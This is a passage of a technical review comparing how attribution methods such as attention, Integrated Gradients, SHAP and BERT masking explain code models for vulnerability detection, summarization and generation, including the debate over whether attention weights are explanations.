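In the second experiment, three detectors were retrained on pairs of SARD programs that differed almost only in the fixed lines. If the attribution methods were the main problem, coverage should have stayed low. For the token-based detector, SHAP's coverage with seven tokens rose from 21 to 34%, and LIME, gradient times input and layer-wise relevance propagation each gained 5 or 6 points. Only DeepLIFT's coverage fell, from 23 to 21%. For the graph detector Reveal, the coverage of Grad-CAM, which combines gradients with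 the network's internal features, rose from 40 to 68%. The gains were small or absent for the third detector. The same attribution methods can thus find many more of the fixed lines when the training data makes those lines more useful for telling programs apart.

The drop in predicted probability became smaller for most methods after retraining, even where coverage rose. Cheng and colleagues conclude that measures based on altering the input are unsuitable for vulnerability detection. That is reasonable if the goal is to find flaws, but the effect of altering tokens is more relevant than agreement with a fix if the goal is to find out what a detector relies on. The two need not rise together, because a detector that spreads its decision over more tokens will react less when seven of them change, even if all seven are in the fixed lines.

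Depending on the detector, 43 to 90% of the random deletions that changed its verdict to "safe" touched none of the labelled lines. Each deletion removed only one to three tokens or nodes, so small changes to harmless code can reverse a verdict. The percentages don't show that the rest of the program matters more than the labelled lines, because most random deletions miss those lines anyway.

### Comments, long functions and other problems in the data

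If low agreement often reflects what the detector learned, an attribution method can help find faults in the training data. Al Debeyan, Hall and Madeyski used Layer Integrated Gradients this way on a reproduction of LineVul in *Emerging Results in Using Explainable AI to Improve Software Vulnerability Prediction* (2025). They summed the signed token scores in each line and counted every line with a positive total as a reason for the verdict.

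By this rule, 62% of the vulnerable lines in the 937 correctly flagged functions contributed to the detector's prediction. In 39% of those functions, at least one comment also contributed, although comments don't affect what a program does. Al Debeyan and colleagues infer that in 38% of cases (43% in their abstract) the detector did not base its prediction on the vulnerable lines. But 62% is a share of lines, not of predictions, and a function with several vulnerable lines may have some that contributed and some that didn't. They also don't report how many harmless lines had positive totals, and if half did, 62% would be only slightly better than chance.

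Al Debeyan and colleagues then removed all comments from the dataset and added the repaired versions of vulnerable functions as safe examples. They also dropped vulnerable functions that differed from their repaired versions only in comments, leaving 7,716 of the 10,900 vulnerable functions. After retraining, the F1 score rose from 0.92 to 0.96, and the share of vulnerable lines with positive totals rose from 62% to 68%. Cleaning the data also changed the test set, so part of the improvement may come from easier test cases. The detector evidently didn't need the comments, since it did at least as well without them. Comments may have received positive scores because the detector used them but could easily learn to do without them, or because the attribution method was wrong.

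The cleaning was still worthwhile, because a detector can't learn anything about security from a vulnerable function that differs from its repaired version only in a comment. Al Debeyan and colleagues used the scores to find a real fault in Big-Vul, but the scores don't prove how much the detector relied on it.

They also examined the 118 vulnerable functions that the detector missed and attributed most of the misses to its 512-token input limit. By their count, 69% of the vulnerable lines in Big-Vul lie beyond this limit. That is hard to reconcile with the 62% above, since a line outside the detector's input can't affect its prediction. Both figures could be right if the 62% is an average over functions and a few very long functions contain most of the vulnerable lines. Replacing CodeBERT with LongCoder, which they ran with inputs of up to 1,024 tokens, raised recall from 88% to 93% on the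 original data but brought no improvement on the cleaned data.

### Large language models

Large language models can process far more code at once, and their prompts often include solved examples. The additional tokens can draw attribution away from the vulnerable lines. A Colorado State University thesis, *The Impact of Few-Shot Examples for LLM-based Code Vulnerability Detection*, applied Layer Integrated Gradients to Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, using prompts with labelled examples chosen for their similarity to the code under test.

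On average, fewer than one of the 50 highest-scored tokens in a prompt (under 2%) was vulnerable, even when the model's answer was correct. Between 40 and 52% of the top 50 were in the examples. The low share of vulnerable tokens is partly to be expected, because they are rare in such prompts. If a prompt had 1,500 tokens and 20 of them were vulnerable, a random selection of 50 would contain 1.3% vulnerable tokens on average. The high scores for the examples may also be appropriate, since the examples are meant to influence the answer and did improve it on Python and JavaScript. The thesis used only one attribution method here, so it doesn't show whether attention or SHAP would have found more of the vulnerable tokens.

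Li, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Attention Is All You Need for LLM-based Code Vulnerability Localization*, give an example in which plain attention fails to find the flaw. They inserted a vulnerability at line 70 of a program and asked a language model to locate it. The model named lines 18, 82 and 92, which had received more attention than the other lines, while line 70 had received little. Attention matched the model's wrong answer, so it seems to have reflected what the model was doing.

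When Li and colleagues told the model to pay attention to line 70, its attention to that line rose sharply and it found the flaw. The same instruction had a smaller effect on attention when line 70 was harmless, and it didn't cause a false alarm. Their method, LOVA, uses this difference:

1. It runs the model once on the numbered program, and then once more for each line with an instruction to pay attention to that line.
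2. For each run, it takes the attention that the prompt's last token puts on every line, summed over heads but kept separate for each layer.
3. It subtracts the values of the first run, and keeps the changes for the highlighted line and for the instruction.
4. A small network, trained for this purpose, turns these changes into a suspicion score for the line.

On Big-Vul and a second collection of C code, LOVA's F1 score was up to 5.3 times that of methods that ask the model for the vulnerable lines, such as step-by-step prompting. These methods are weak baselines on long programs. In Li and colleagues' own trials, direct questions found the right line less than 5% of the time once a program exceeded 300 lines. The gain shows that attention contains usable information about the flaw, but not that attention weights by themselves rank lines better than gradients or SHAP. LOVA also needs a separate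 model run for every line, so it loses attention's usual advantage of requiring less computation.

### Training a model to name the lines

LOVA trains a small network on labelled lines, which ordinary attribution methods don't use. *LocVul* (Kalouptsoglou, Siavvas and colleagues, 2026) uses two models instead of attribution. CodeBERT classifies functions as vulnerable or not, and a 223-million-parameter version of CodeT5 then generates the vulnerable lines of each flagged function. CodeT5 is trained on vulnerable functions paired with the lines that their fixes changed.

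The second model sometimes writes a line that isn't in the function, such as `copyString(buffer, input);` where the code has `strcpy(buffer, input);`. LocVul then replaces it with the most similar line in the function, as measured by embeddings. The analyst sees the resulting lines first, followed by the rest of the function in its original order. Unlike a ranking by attention, the output also suggests how many lines are vulnerable.

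On Big-Vul, LocVul found vulnerable lines more accurately than LineVul-style attention, and users had to read less code to find them. LocVul is therefore the better choice for someone who wants to find the flaw, though its advantage is expected because it was trained on the same kind of label used to score it. Its output doesn't explain the detector's prediction, however, because LocVul works independently of the detector. If CodeBERT flagged a function because of its punctuation, LocVul could still point to the right line.

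## Results for models that summarize and generate code

When a model writes a summary or a program, each input token has a separate attribution score for every output token. A 40-token description and a 60-token program produce 2,400 scores, which researchers have to reduce to 40 before they can rank the description's tokens.

### One score per input token

The simplest solution is to add up an input token's scores over all the output tokens. Kou, Chen and colleagues (2024) do this for most of the methods they compare in *Do Large Language Models Pay Similar Attention Like Human Programmers*. With signed scores, however, opposite effects cancel out. If the word "sorted" in a description scores 0.4 for one output token and −0.4 for another, its total is 0, although it affects both. In *Do Machines and Humans Focus on Similar Code?*, which studies summarization, Li, Zhang and colleagues add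 up absolute values instead, which would give the word 0.8. They got similar results with signed scores. With absolute values, though, small estimation errors accumulate over a long output instead of averaging out.

Another approach treats the whole output as one result. Researchers change part of the prompt, run the model again, and measure how similar the new text is to the old. This works even with models that return only text. But one different token early in a program can change everything after it, and two programs that do the same thing can look quite different.

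Researchers also have to decide which input tokens to score, because prompts often mix instructions with code. Li and colleagues asked models to summarize Java methods but scored only the tokens of the method. If they had scored the instruction too, it might have received much of the attribution, since a model may not write a summary without it.

### Words that programmers marked

Kou and colleagues compared twelve ways of scoring the words in a task description. Their 1,138 tasks come from HumanEval and MBPP, two collections of short Python exercises. Two programmers marked the words they considered essential to each task, such as an operation or a condition, and a third checked part of their work. They marked an average of 7 out of 29.6 words per task.

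Kou and colleagues call all twelve scores "model attention", but only six of them use attention weights. These six sum the weights from the first layer, the last layer or all layers, either while the model reads the description or while it writes the code. Four others use saliency or gradient times input, again during reading or writing. The last two change the prompt. SHAP uses 50 changed prompts per task. BERT masking hides one word at a time, lets the text model BERT fill the gap, and measures how much the generated code changes. Integrated Gradients was not among the twelve.

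The table shows averages over five open models with 1.3 to 6 billion parameters. Krippendorff's alpha measures agreement, where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than chance.

| Method family | F1, top 5 | F1, top 10 | F1, top 20 | Alpha, top 5 | Alpha, top 10 | Alpha, top 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT masking | 45.7% | 51.4% | 52.1% | 0.27 | 0.26 | 0.12 |
| Gradients (four scores) | 37.5–38.3% | 46.0–47.9% | 48.0–49.2% | 0.20–0.22 | 0.28–0.31 | 0.22–0.24 |
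| Attention (six scores) | 24.4–33.2% | 39.8–47.2% | 50.3–51.4% | 0.00–0.12 | 0.14–0.27 | 0.22–0.24 |
| SHAP | 30.6% | 41.5% | 48.0% | 0.11 | 0.18 | 0.16 |

BERT masking has the highest F1 score at every cut-off, but it has the highest alpha only at top 5. The gradient methods have higher alpha at top 10, although Kou and colleagues write that BERT masking leads there too. The methods differ little at top 20, probably because many MBPP descriptions are a single sentence, so the top 20 excludes few of their words.

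The averages also hide large differences between models. At top 10, last-layer attention reaches an F1 score of 61% on CodeParrot, compared with 52% for BERT masking. On GPT-J, first-layer attention reaches only 27%.

Kou and colleagues don't report the precision of a random ranking, but it should be about the same at every cut-off, because a random ranking picks marked words in proportion to their number. SHAP's precision is 33 to 35% at top 5, top 10 and top 20 on all the models, so it seems to rank the words hardly better than chance. This may be because 50 changed prompts are too few for a description of 30 words. On the open models, BERT masking's precision falls from about 50% at top 5 to 37% at top 20, as it should if the ranking puts marked words first.

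First-layer attention does worse than chance on GPT-J and CodeGen, where only 7 to 10% of its top five words are marked. Many MBPP tasks begin with "Write a function to", which tells a programmer little, and early tokens tend to receive more attention in decoder-only models. Adding up attention as the model generates code should reduce this bias, since every generated token can attend to the whole description. This raises the average F1 score at top 5 for all three choices of layer, but it doesn't help the first layer of these two models.

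Part of BERT masking's lead may come from BERT's own predictions. When BERT fills a gap with the original word, the prompt doesn't change, so the word should get no credit. BERT can restore "a" or "to" much more easily than "largest" or "prime", so the method tends to rank informative words first, regardless of how the code model uses them. This would explain why its top-5 F1 scores are so similar across the five open models (44 to 47%), while those of the gradient methods range from 29 to 51%.

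BERT masking has an F1 score of only 30% at top 5 on GPT-4. Kou and colleagues suggest that very large models may have developed a different way of reasoning from programmers. A simpler possible explanation is that GPT-4's code varied from run to run even with the same prompt. BERT masking would then treat a word as important even when BERT had restored the original word and left the prompt unchanged.

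### Errors and user ratings

Kou and colleagues also used BERT masking to examine 211 incorrect programs by CodeGen and GPT-4, and found that the method could explain 57 of the errors (27%). In one task, the code had to match an "a" followed by zero or more "b"s, but the model's code required at least one "b". None of the words in "followed by zero or more" received a high score.

In 25 of the 57 cases, however, the right word had a high score and the model still wrote the wrong code. For example, when asked for the *n*th Bell number, CodeGen relied on the word "bell" but computed a factorial. In the other 32 cases, or 15% of all the errors, the model seemed to overlook something. This share is hard to interpret without knowing how often the same kinds of words get low scores when the code is correct.

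In a separate study, 22 students rated highlighted descriptions on a scale from 1 to 7. They preferred SHAP (average 5.04) to gradient times input (4.56) and attention (3.48). SHAP also came first when the students judged how well the highlights matched their own reading. Yet it had matched the marked words poorly, so the two ways of measuring agreement with people gave conflicting results. The students didn't see BERT masking, the method that had matched the marked words best.

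### What agreement with people can show

The measured agreement between models and programmers depends heavily on the scoring method. For GPT-J on the same tasks, the F1 score at top 5 is 6% with first-layer attention during reading and 45% with BERT masking. Kou and colleagues conclude from the low agreement that language models do not reason about programming tasks like human programmers, but as with vulnerable lines, low agreement can come from the model or from the method.

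High agreement is just as ambiguous, because a method that always ranks nouns and verbs above articles would agree fairly well with the programmers without using any information about the model. BERT masking does test the model, since it changes a word and observes the generated code. That is some reason to think it is faithful to the model, but the reason doesn't depend on which words the programmers marked.

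### Eye movements during summarization

Li and colleagues used eye tracking instead of marked words. Their data came from 27 programmers who read and summarized Java methods, and the study used 68 of those methods. They computed how often and how long the programmers' eyes rested on each token, then compared these values with SHAP scores for GPT-4, GPT-3.5 with and without example summaries, StarCoder, Code Llama and the smaller NeuralCodeSum.

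They calculated a rank correlation for each Java method. For any pairing of a model with an eye-tracking measure, the correlation was statistically significant in at most 22% of the methods, and even in those it was weak on average. Chance alone would make about 5% significant, so some methods may show a slight relationship, but there is no general one. The summaries were also no better when SHAP scores and eye movements agreed more closely.

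By contrast, any two of the models had significantly correlated scores in 85% of the methods. The SHAP library may account for part of this correlation. When a model returns only text, the library uses a second language model to estimate how likely the output is. If the same second model was used for several of the six, that alone would make their scores more alike.

It is also unclear how much SHAP scores should agree with where programmers look. Agreement between two programmers reading the same method would be a better baseline than agreement between two models, since people may differ a lot in where they look. A programmer may also look at a token for a long time because it is difficult, even if it contributes nothing to the summary. The result is therefore good evidence that SHAP scores don't predict where programmers look, but weak evidence about whether SHAP finds the tokens these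 models use.

Other studies used different tasks and methods and reached different results. According to Li and colleagues, Paltenghi and colleagues found that CodeGen's attention resembled the eye movements of programmers answering questions about code. In an earlier study of summarization, Paltenghi and Pradel found little agreement between people and the attention weights of smaller models.

### Testing attention on copied tokens

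*Explainable AI for Software Engineering*, a University of Calgary thesis by Haji Mohammadkhani (2023), checks attention against the model's behaviour before using it as an explanation. The idea is that when a model writes a token that also occurs in its input, it has often copied the token from there, so a good explanation should rank that input token high.

The thesis tests CodeBERT and GraphCodeBERT, a related model that was also trained on how data flows through programs. Each has a six-layer decoder that writes the output. At every step, each layer assigns attention weights to the input tokens. Haji Mohammadkhani records the rank of the matching token as a percentage of the input length. A random ranking would average about 50%. The table shows the results for the last three layers.

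| Task | Output tokens that also occur in the input | Average rank of the matching token | Matching token in the top three |
|---|---|---|---|
| Translating Java to C# | 53–71% | under 3% | over 80% |
| Repairing Java code | 95–100% | under 4% | almost 70% |
| Describing Java or Python code | 30–41% | under 13% | 20–30% |

The matching token ranks much lower in the first layers, so the choice of layer matters here too. The tests on vulnerable lines showed the opposite pattern, with first-layer attention doing better than last-layer attention. But those tests used the attention weights between input tokens, while the thesis uses the weights from the output to the input.

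Copying is a better standard than human judgement because it is something the model does. But an output token can match an input token without being copied from it. A model that translates Java to C# can begin with `public` because it learned that pattern in training, without using the `public` in its input. The test also ignores output tokens that don't occur in the input, which make up most of the text in descriptions. Haji Mohammadkhani acknowledges that the results don't prove causation, but concludes that attention is a suitable explanation method for these models. This is plausible for translation and repair, but the evidence for descriptions is weak. The test also can't show whether attention is the best choice, because it doesn't compare attention with gradients or SHAP.

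The second part of the thesis uses attention to examine what the models focus on in each task. When they describe code, names receive 63 to 75% of the attention, after correcting for how many tokens of each kind there are. The function's own name alone receives 39 to 54%. In translation, calls, types and keywords together receive 51%, slightly more than names. These differences are plausible, but that doesn't show that the models rely on those tokens. GraphCodeBERT's attention ranked the matching tokens slightly higher than CodeBERT's did, yet its descriptions were much worse, with BLEU scores of 4 to 5 out of 100 compared with 18 to 19.

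### Scoring parts of a prompt with FeatureSHAP

Scores for single tokens are hard to read when a prompt contains several requirements. FeatureSHAP, by Vitale and colleagues, therefore scores larger parts. A language model splits a written prompt into phrases or sentences, while for source code, a parser separates the function's header from its top-level statements. FeatureSHAP then removes parts of the input, runs the model again and compares the new output with the original. It compares generated code using CodeBLEU, a similarity measure that accounts for syntax and data flow. It then estimates a Shapley value for each part from these similarities.

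The split affects the Shapley values. Over ten attempts per prompt, the language model produced its most common split 86% of the time on average. For a few prompts, that share was as low as 20%, so repeating the procedure could produce a noticeably different explanation.

In their main test, Vitale and colleagues add irrelevant text to prompts, either a nonsense sentence, such as one about zebras in caves, or part of another task. This text leaves the output unchanged, so it should get no credit. The December 2025 preprint compares FeatureSHAP with random scores and with scores from GPT-5-mini, which estimates which parts of the prompt mattered after reading the prompt and output. The 2026 journal version adds TokenSHAP, a Shapley method that removes single tokens. The table shows the average share of credit given to the added text, as a range over four models (GPT-4.1-nano and three sizes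 of Qwen2.5-Coder).

| Added text and task | FeatureSHAP | TokenSHAP | GPT-5-mini | Random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nonsense, code generation | 1.0–2.9% | 4.4–10.2% | not tested | 16.1–18.0% |
| Nonsense, summarization | 1.7–4.9% | 4.1–9.7% | not tested | 17.3–19.4% |
| Part of another task, code generation | 0.9–2.5% | 6.7–10.7% | 1.4–2.8% | 14.6–17.0% |
| Part of another task, summarization | 1.7–3.5% | 4.9–12.3% | 2.2–3.1% | 16.3–19.0% |

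FeatureSHAP rates the added text as least important in most cases, but the noise test favours it. Removing the added text restores the original prompt, and Vitale and colleagues kept only cases where that prompt leads to the same output. A method that removes one part at a time is thus almost certain to find that the added text has no effect. FeatureSHAP comes close to this method, since it tried only about seven combinations of parts per prompt for code generation and five for summarization in the measurements of how much computation it needs. However, the paper also mentions exact Shapley values for the noise test, which would need many more combinations and make the test harder. TokenSHAP removes single words from the added text, and the broken sentence that remains may well change the output.

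GPT-5-mini does nearly as well as FeatureSHAP without running the model it is supposed to explain. GPT-5-mini can recognize text that doesn't belong in a prompt, so a method can score well on this test without identifying what the model relies on.

With GPT-4.1-nano, FeatureSHAP took about 15 seconds and cost about $0.002 to explain a generated program, while TokenSHAP took 51 seconds and cost $0.015. FeatureSHAP's median ratings in the practitioner survey were 4 out of 5, although one participant worried about accepting code that handled the highlighted requirements and ignored the others.

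### Finding a sufficient set of tokens with CodeQ

*On Explaining (Large) Language Models For Code Using Global Code-Based Explanations* (Palacio, Khati and colleagues, 2025) presents CodeQ, a method that searches for a small set of earlier tokens that is enough for the model to predict the next one. CodeQ starts with no tokens and repeatedly adds the one that most raises the probability of the prediction, until the model makes the original prediction from the set alone. The input tokens it can choose from include both the prompt and the code the model has already written.

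In one example, the model predicts `else`. The set of tokens that CodeQ finds includes "if" twice, but both occurrences come from the written description, not from an `if` statement in the code. CodeQ labels each token with its role, such as loop, operator or noun, and combines the results over many predictions to show which kinds of token the model tends to use.

Like SIVAND, CodeQ tests only whether a set is sufficient, not whether it is necessary. It also trains the model further on inputs with missing tokens, as the remedy by Hase and colleagues does, so the explanation applies to a changed model.

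Palacio and colleagues applied CodeQ to a version of CodeParrot with 110 million parameters. Indentation, punctuation and expressions were among the most frequent token types in the sets, while conditionals were less frequent. The researchers take this as a sign that the model relies on meaningless details. But indentation and punctuation are so common in Python that even randomly chosen sets would contain a lot of them. Indentation also marks the current block, which is highly relevant to predicting the next token.

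The evaluation tests whether CodeQ is applicable and useful, but not whether it finds the right tokens more often than gradients, SHAP or attention. Participants in the user study found its explanations readable and informative. However, when asked which tokens had led to a prediction, they chose different ones from CodeQ. The difference could be due to the model or to CodeQ's method.

### Long prompts and coding agents

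FeatureSHAP's tests include newer models than those in the other studies, including open models with up to 32 billion parameters, but the tasks are still short and involve a single function. A coding agent may read dozens of files, run tests and revise its work. If its context has 100,000 tokens divided into 500 parts, explaining a single step by removing each part once means processing about 50 million tokens. CodeQ's search would be slower still, because it tries every remaining token each time it adds one.

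Removing a file could also lead the agent to take different actions, after which the two runs can't be compared step by step. Researchers can avoid this by keeping the record of earlier steps fixed and explaining only the next one. The explanation then leaves out any influence the file had on those earlier steps, and it may attribute information to the agent's notes that came from the file.

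## Why attention ranks first and gradient methods miss cases

Attention ranked first both against minimal fragments and on vulnerable lines, but neither comparison included an experiment to find out why. Wang and colleagues suggest, without testing it, that attention helps models learn the right features. Other explanations are mostly inferences from the published numbers, some about what each method measures and some about how researchers cut, summed and sorted the scores.

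### Names, paths and long lines

Attention may do well on minimal fragments partly because it favours identifiers. Between half and three quarters of the fragments consist only of identifiers. Haji Mohammadkhani's thesis found that identifiers receive 63 to 75% of the attention when CodeBERT describes code, even after correcting for how common they are. Any method that ranked identifiers first would do better on these fragments, whether or not it picked the right ones.

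A preference for names could explain much of attention's score at the looser cut-offs, but to lead at the strict ones, attention must also find the right names. Suppose a function has 60 tokens, 25 of them names, and its fragment consists of seven names. A ranking that lists the names first, in random order, always covers the whole fragment at top 50%, while a fully random ranking covers it 0.5% of the time. At top 30%, the names-first ranking covers it only 6.6% of the time. The top tenth of the names-first ranking holds 24% of the fragment's tokens on average, whereas attention on CodeBERT reached 62%. Counting the token types among each method's top tokens, and adding the names-first ranking as a control, would separate the effect of preferring names from that of finding the right ones.

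On code2vec, attention's lead may also come from selecting paths instead of tokens, but the scores at top 90% count against this explanation. In a function with 20 leaves and all 190 possible paths, each leaf is on 19 paths. Dropping the bottom tenth, which is also 19 paths, would therefore miss at most one leaf. Coverage should be close to 100%, but Wang and colleagues report 69%. This argument isn't conclusive, because code2vec's limits on path length and width leave some tokens with few paths or none. Converting path weights to token scores before making the cut would settle whether path selection contributes to attention's lead.

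Line length may help attention find vulnerable lines, but it is unlikely to explain attention's whole lead. Summed attention favours long lines, which may be more likely to change in a fix simply because they contain more code. Saliency scores are absolute values, so summing them should favour long lines too. Yet in the LineVul comparison, saliency found a vulnerable line among the top ten in 58% of functions, against 65% for attention.

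Pintore and colleagues provide a more direct test, because they recomputed their line scores from absolute token scores and got results very close to those from signed scores. If favouring long lines helped much, this change should have raised Integrated Gradients' scores. But the test is weak, because their alignment scores were all close to what a flat map might achieve, and such a measure could easily miss a real change in the ranking. Ranking lines by length alone would settle the question more directly.

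### Whether attention weights explain predictions

Attention might also come first because its weights do reflect what the model uses. Researchers have argued about this since 2019, mostly using text classifiers. In *Attention is not Explanation*, Jain and Wallace (2019) mainly studied BiLSTMs, networks that read a text in both directions, with a single attention layer on top. They expected the weights of a faithful explanation to agree with other measures of importance, and different weights to lead to different predictions.

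Jain and Wallace measured agreement with Kendall's τ, which is 1 for identical rankings and 0 for unrelated ones. Across datasets and classes, the average τ ranged from 0.08 to 0.47 between attention and gradients, and from 0.05 to 0.44 between attention and the effect of deleting one word at a time. Gradients and deletion usually agreed with each other considerably better than either did with attention. Jain and Wallace don't treat gradients as the right answer, and they acknowledge that many irrelevant words can lower τ. But that noise should also have lowered the agreement between gradients and deletion.

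In a simpler network, where each word's vector depends only on that word, attention agreed with gradients much better, at 0.48 to 0.84. Jain and Wallace suspect that the BiLSTM weakens the agreement because it mixes information from the whole text into every position. A large weight on a position is therefore not necessarily a large weight on the word there.

By this reasoning, attention should be more reliable on code2vec than on CodeBERT. Code2vec computes each path's vector from the path and its two end tokens, while CodeBERT mixes information between tokens in every layer. The evidence on code is mixed. In the minimal-fragment test, attention covered more fragments on code2vec than on CodeBERT at top 10% (52.5% versus 42.0%). But when Rabin and colleagues compared attention with SIVAND's fragments, the overlap was lowest for code2vec (64%) and highest for a transformer (86%).

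To test the second expectation, Jain and Wallace shuffled the attention weights of each text 100 times without changing the rest of the network. In a negative film review where the word "waste" had a high weight, the median change in the output was only 0.006. They then searched for weights that differed as much as possible from the original ones but changed the output by no more than 0.01. For many texts, they found weights that were almost completely different. In the film review, they could move the high weight from "waste" to "was" and get essentially the same prediction.

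The diabetes task was an exception. When the model recognized diabetes from a hospital discharge summary, changing the attention weights did change its prediction, probably because a few words decided the answer. Many code models may behave the same way, since a few names often decide their predictions.

In *Is Attention Interpretable?*, Serrano and Smith (2019) also altered the attention weights of trained text classifiers. Higher weights tended to have a larger effect on the prediction, but ranking the weights by their gradients often predicted the effect better than ranking them by size. They concluded that attention is a noisy indicator of importance.

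Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, object that no model produced the alternative weights in these searches. The search sets new weights for each text separately, whereas a real network computes its attention weights using parameters trained jointly with the rest of the network. They also argue that attention can be one explanation among several, so finding another doesn't make it false.

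Wiegreffe and Pinter propose first checking whether a model needs attention at all. They fixed all the attention weights at the same value, retrained the model and compared its F1 score. On two sets of news articles the score fell by less than 0.01, so they dropped them from the rest of the study. On the diabetes data it fell from 0.78 to 0.71. Code2vec passes this test, because Alon and colleagues found that a version without learned attention weights named methods less accurately.

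In another test, they used the BiLSTM's attention weights to guide a simpler network that processes each word on its own. If the weights carry information about which words matter, the simpler network should perform better. They compared the BiLSTM's weights with equal weights, weights that the simpler network learned itself, and weights from an adversary, a complete model trained to imitate the BiLSTM's predictions while using different attention weights. The table gives the simpler network's F1 scores.

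| Dataset | Equal weights | Its own weights | Weights from the BiLSTM | Weights from the adversary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diabetes | 0.404 | 0.699 | 0.753 | 0.503 |
| Anemia | 0.873 | 0.920 | 0.931 | 0.932 |
| Short film reviews | 0.812 | 0.817 | 0.824 | 0.592 |
| Long film reviews | 0.863 | 0.888 | 0.905 | 0.700 |

The BiLSTM's weights beat the equal weights and the self-learned ones on all four datasets, though by very little on short film reviews, so they contain information about the words. The adversary's weights were poor guides on three of the four datasets, but the adversary succeeded at its main task. On long film reviews, for example, one version matched the original's F1 score of about 0.90 with clearly different attention.

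The two papers are more compatible than they appear from their titles. Attention weights can be good hints about which words matter for a task even if they don't determine why a model made a particular prediction. Wiegreffe and Pinter themselves caution anyone who wants a single faithful explanation. In code, attention could therefore rank the decisive names high simply because they are informative about the task, and the model will often use informative names.

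### Later evidence on attention

The dispute has led researchers to modify attention in many ways. *Order in the Court* (2021) lists several, including guiding attention during training, forcing most weights to zero, and accounting for the length of the vectors that the weights multiply. It also cites Bastings and Filippova, who asked why anyone should worry about whether attention is faithful when saliency methods already exist. *Attention Meets Post-hoc Interpretability* (2024) notes that both sides rely mainly on experiments, and cites work finding that the answer depends heavily on the task.

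*Attention cannot be an Explanation* (2022) reports a study of how well attention helps people understand a model, and concludes that attention cannot serve as an explanation. But an explanation can be faithful to the model even if it fails to help people understand it.

Mihaila also compared Integrated Gradients and SHAP against words that people had marked. The table shows F1 scores for BERT, with attention taken from its last layer.

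| Method | Film reviews | Grammatical errors | Hate speech |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attention | 0.327 | 0.353 | 0.362 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.287 | 0.342 | 0.345 |
| SHAP | 0.330 | 0.330 | 0.276 |
| Random marking | 0.258 | 0.387 | 0.293 |

Attention beats Integrated Gradients on all three tasks and SHAP on two, which resembles the results on code. But most of the differences are small, and random marking beats all three methods on grammatical errors. Only this comparison with random marking shows that attention fails on one of the tasks. The scores also measure only plausibility.

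Attention also outperformed gradient methods in a translation experiment. In *Evaluating Explainable AI Attribution Methods in Neural Machine Translation*, Nourbakhsh, Lamsiyah and colleagues (2026) computed attribution scores on a trained translation model and inserted them into the attention mechanism of a smaller, untrained one. They reasoned that better explanations should help the smaller model translate better. Scores from attention and two other methods consistently helped most, while Integrated Gradients and GradientSHAP gave smaller and less consistent gains.

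This design probably suits attention, because scores that already have the form of attention weights should fit most easily into another model's attention. Another result supports this. When Nourbakhsh and colleagues trained another transformer to reproduce each method's scores, the scores it reproduced most accurately were also the most helpful. However, scores that a transformer can easily reproduce are not necessarily faithful.

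*Applied Explainability for Large Language Models* (Kancharla, 2026) reports the opposite ranking on film reviews. Integrated Gradients most consistently highlighted words that express an opinion, while attention rollout often favoured punctuation and the marker at the start of the input. The evidence is weak because the study is small and relies mostly on inspecting examples. Rollout is also a different score from the received attention that LineVul uses. Still, these studies give no reason to expect attention to rank first in general.

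### Why Integrated Gradients ranks needed tokens last

Full coverage counts a fragment as missed if even one of its tokens is missing, which exaggerates the gap between attention and Integrated Gradients. On CodeBERT, the top tenth of attention's ranking contains 2.6 times as many fragment tokens as the top tenth of Integrated Gradients' ranking, but almost seven times as many whole fragments. The gap exists even without this strict measure, since Integrated Gradients places nearly half of the fragment tokens in the bottom tenth of its ranking.

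When tokens interact, a token the prediction depends on can get a negative score, which could explain why so many needed tokens come last. Suppose *x*₁ stands for `mItems` and *x*₂ for `add`, and a model's output for the name `addItem` is 3*x*₁*x*₂ − 2*x*₂. On its own, `add` lowers the output, perhaps because it occurs in many methods with other names, but it raises the output when `mItems` is also present. The output is 1 with both tokens and 0 without `add`, so `add` is necessary. But Integrated Gradients, starting from zero, gives `mItems` 1.5 and `add` −0.5, so a signed ranking would put `add` last.

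Wang and colleagues write that they chose the features with the "highest attribution scores", which suggests but doesn't confirm that they ranked by signed score. Anyone who has the scores can test this explanation by re-sorting them by absolute value. Missed tokens with large negative scores would move to the top, while those with scores close to zero would stay near the bottom. The line-level test by Pintore and colleagues can't be used to distinguish these cases because it used sums over whole lines.

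Signs are probably only part of the explanation. In the example with `mItems` and `add`, the Shapley values are also 1.5 and −0.5, so SHAP should have the same problem. Yet on CodeBERT, SHAP ranked only 5.5% of the fragment tokens in the last tenth, compared with 45% for Integrated Gradients.

The choice of baseline may explain some of the low scores, since it made a large difference in the planted-feature tests on text. A zero embedding may lead the model to predict a particular name, and the scores would then partly explain why the actual prediction isn't that name. SHAP used the same zero baseline, so the baseline alone can't explain why the two methods differ, but it could still lower the scores of both. Repeating the test with mask tokens and padding tokens as baselines would show whether the fragment tokens rank higher.

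Integrated Gradients and SHAP differ in the path they take from the baseline to the program, at least if SHAP removed whole tokens. Integrated Gradients measures gradients for scaled-down embeddings, which the model never saw in training, so these gradients may have little to do with how it handles real code.

CodeBERT's architecture may make this worse. Its layer normalization steps repeatedly rescale each token's vector to a standard size, so vectors at 10% of their full length may produce nearly the same result as vectors at full length. Most of the change in output would then happen very close to the baseline, where evenly spaced steps could miss it. This is a conjecture, but it is easy to test by plotting the output along the path and checking whether the scores add up to the difference in output between the input and the baseline.

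The five highest Integrated Gradients scores published for `addItem` add up to 0.34, and the lowest of the five is 0.0092. Seq-GNN gave `addItem` a probability of 0.743. If all the scores together account for the rise to that probability from a baseline near zero, the remaining 46 tokens must contribute 0.41. None of them can score above 0.0092, so nearly all of them, including brackets, would need to score close to that limit.

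This is very unlikely, so at least one assumption must be wrong. The inner nodes of the syntax tree may have received the missing credit, or the blank program may already have a high probability of `addItem`. The scores may also be for some other output, such as the logit. Or the calculation may have used too few steps, which would make the ranking itself unreliable. Publishing the total and the output for the baseline would narrow down the possibilities.

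### Why SHAP spreads its credit

Shapley values divide credit among tokens that can replace one another, such as the three occurrences of `mItems` in `addItem`. If the name is worth 0.3 and the copies are interchangeable, each gets 0.1. A different token worth 0.15 then outranks each copy, although it matters half as much as the name. Integrated Gradients can divide credit in the same way.

Repetition affects attention less. If the three copies have equal query-key similarities, the softmax gives them equal weights. Adding a copy shrinks every existing weight in the row by the same factor, so the tokens' ranking doesn't change. This may be one reason attention does better on programs that repeat their important names.

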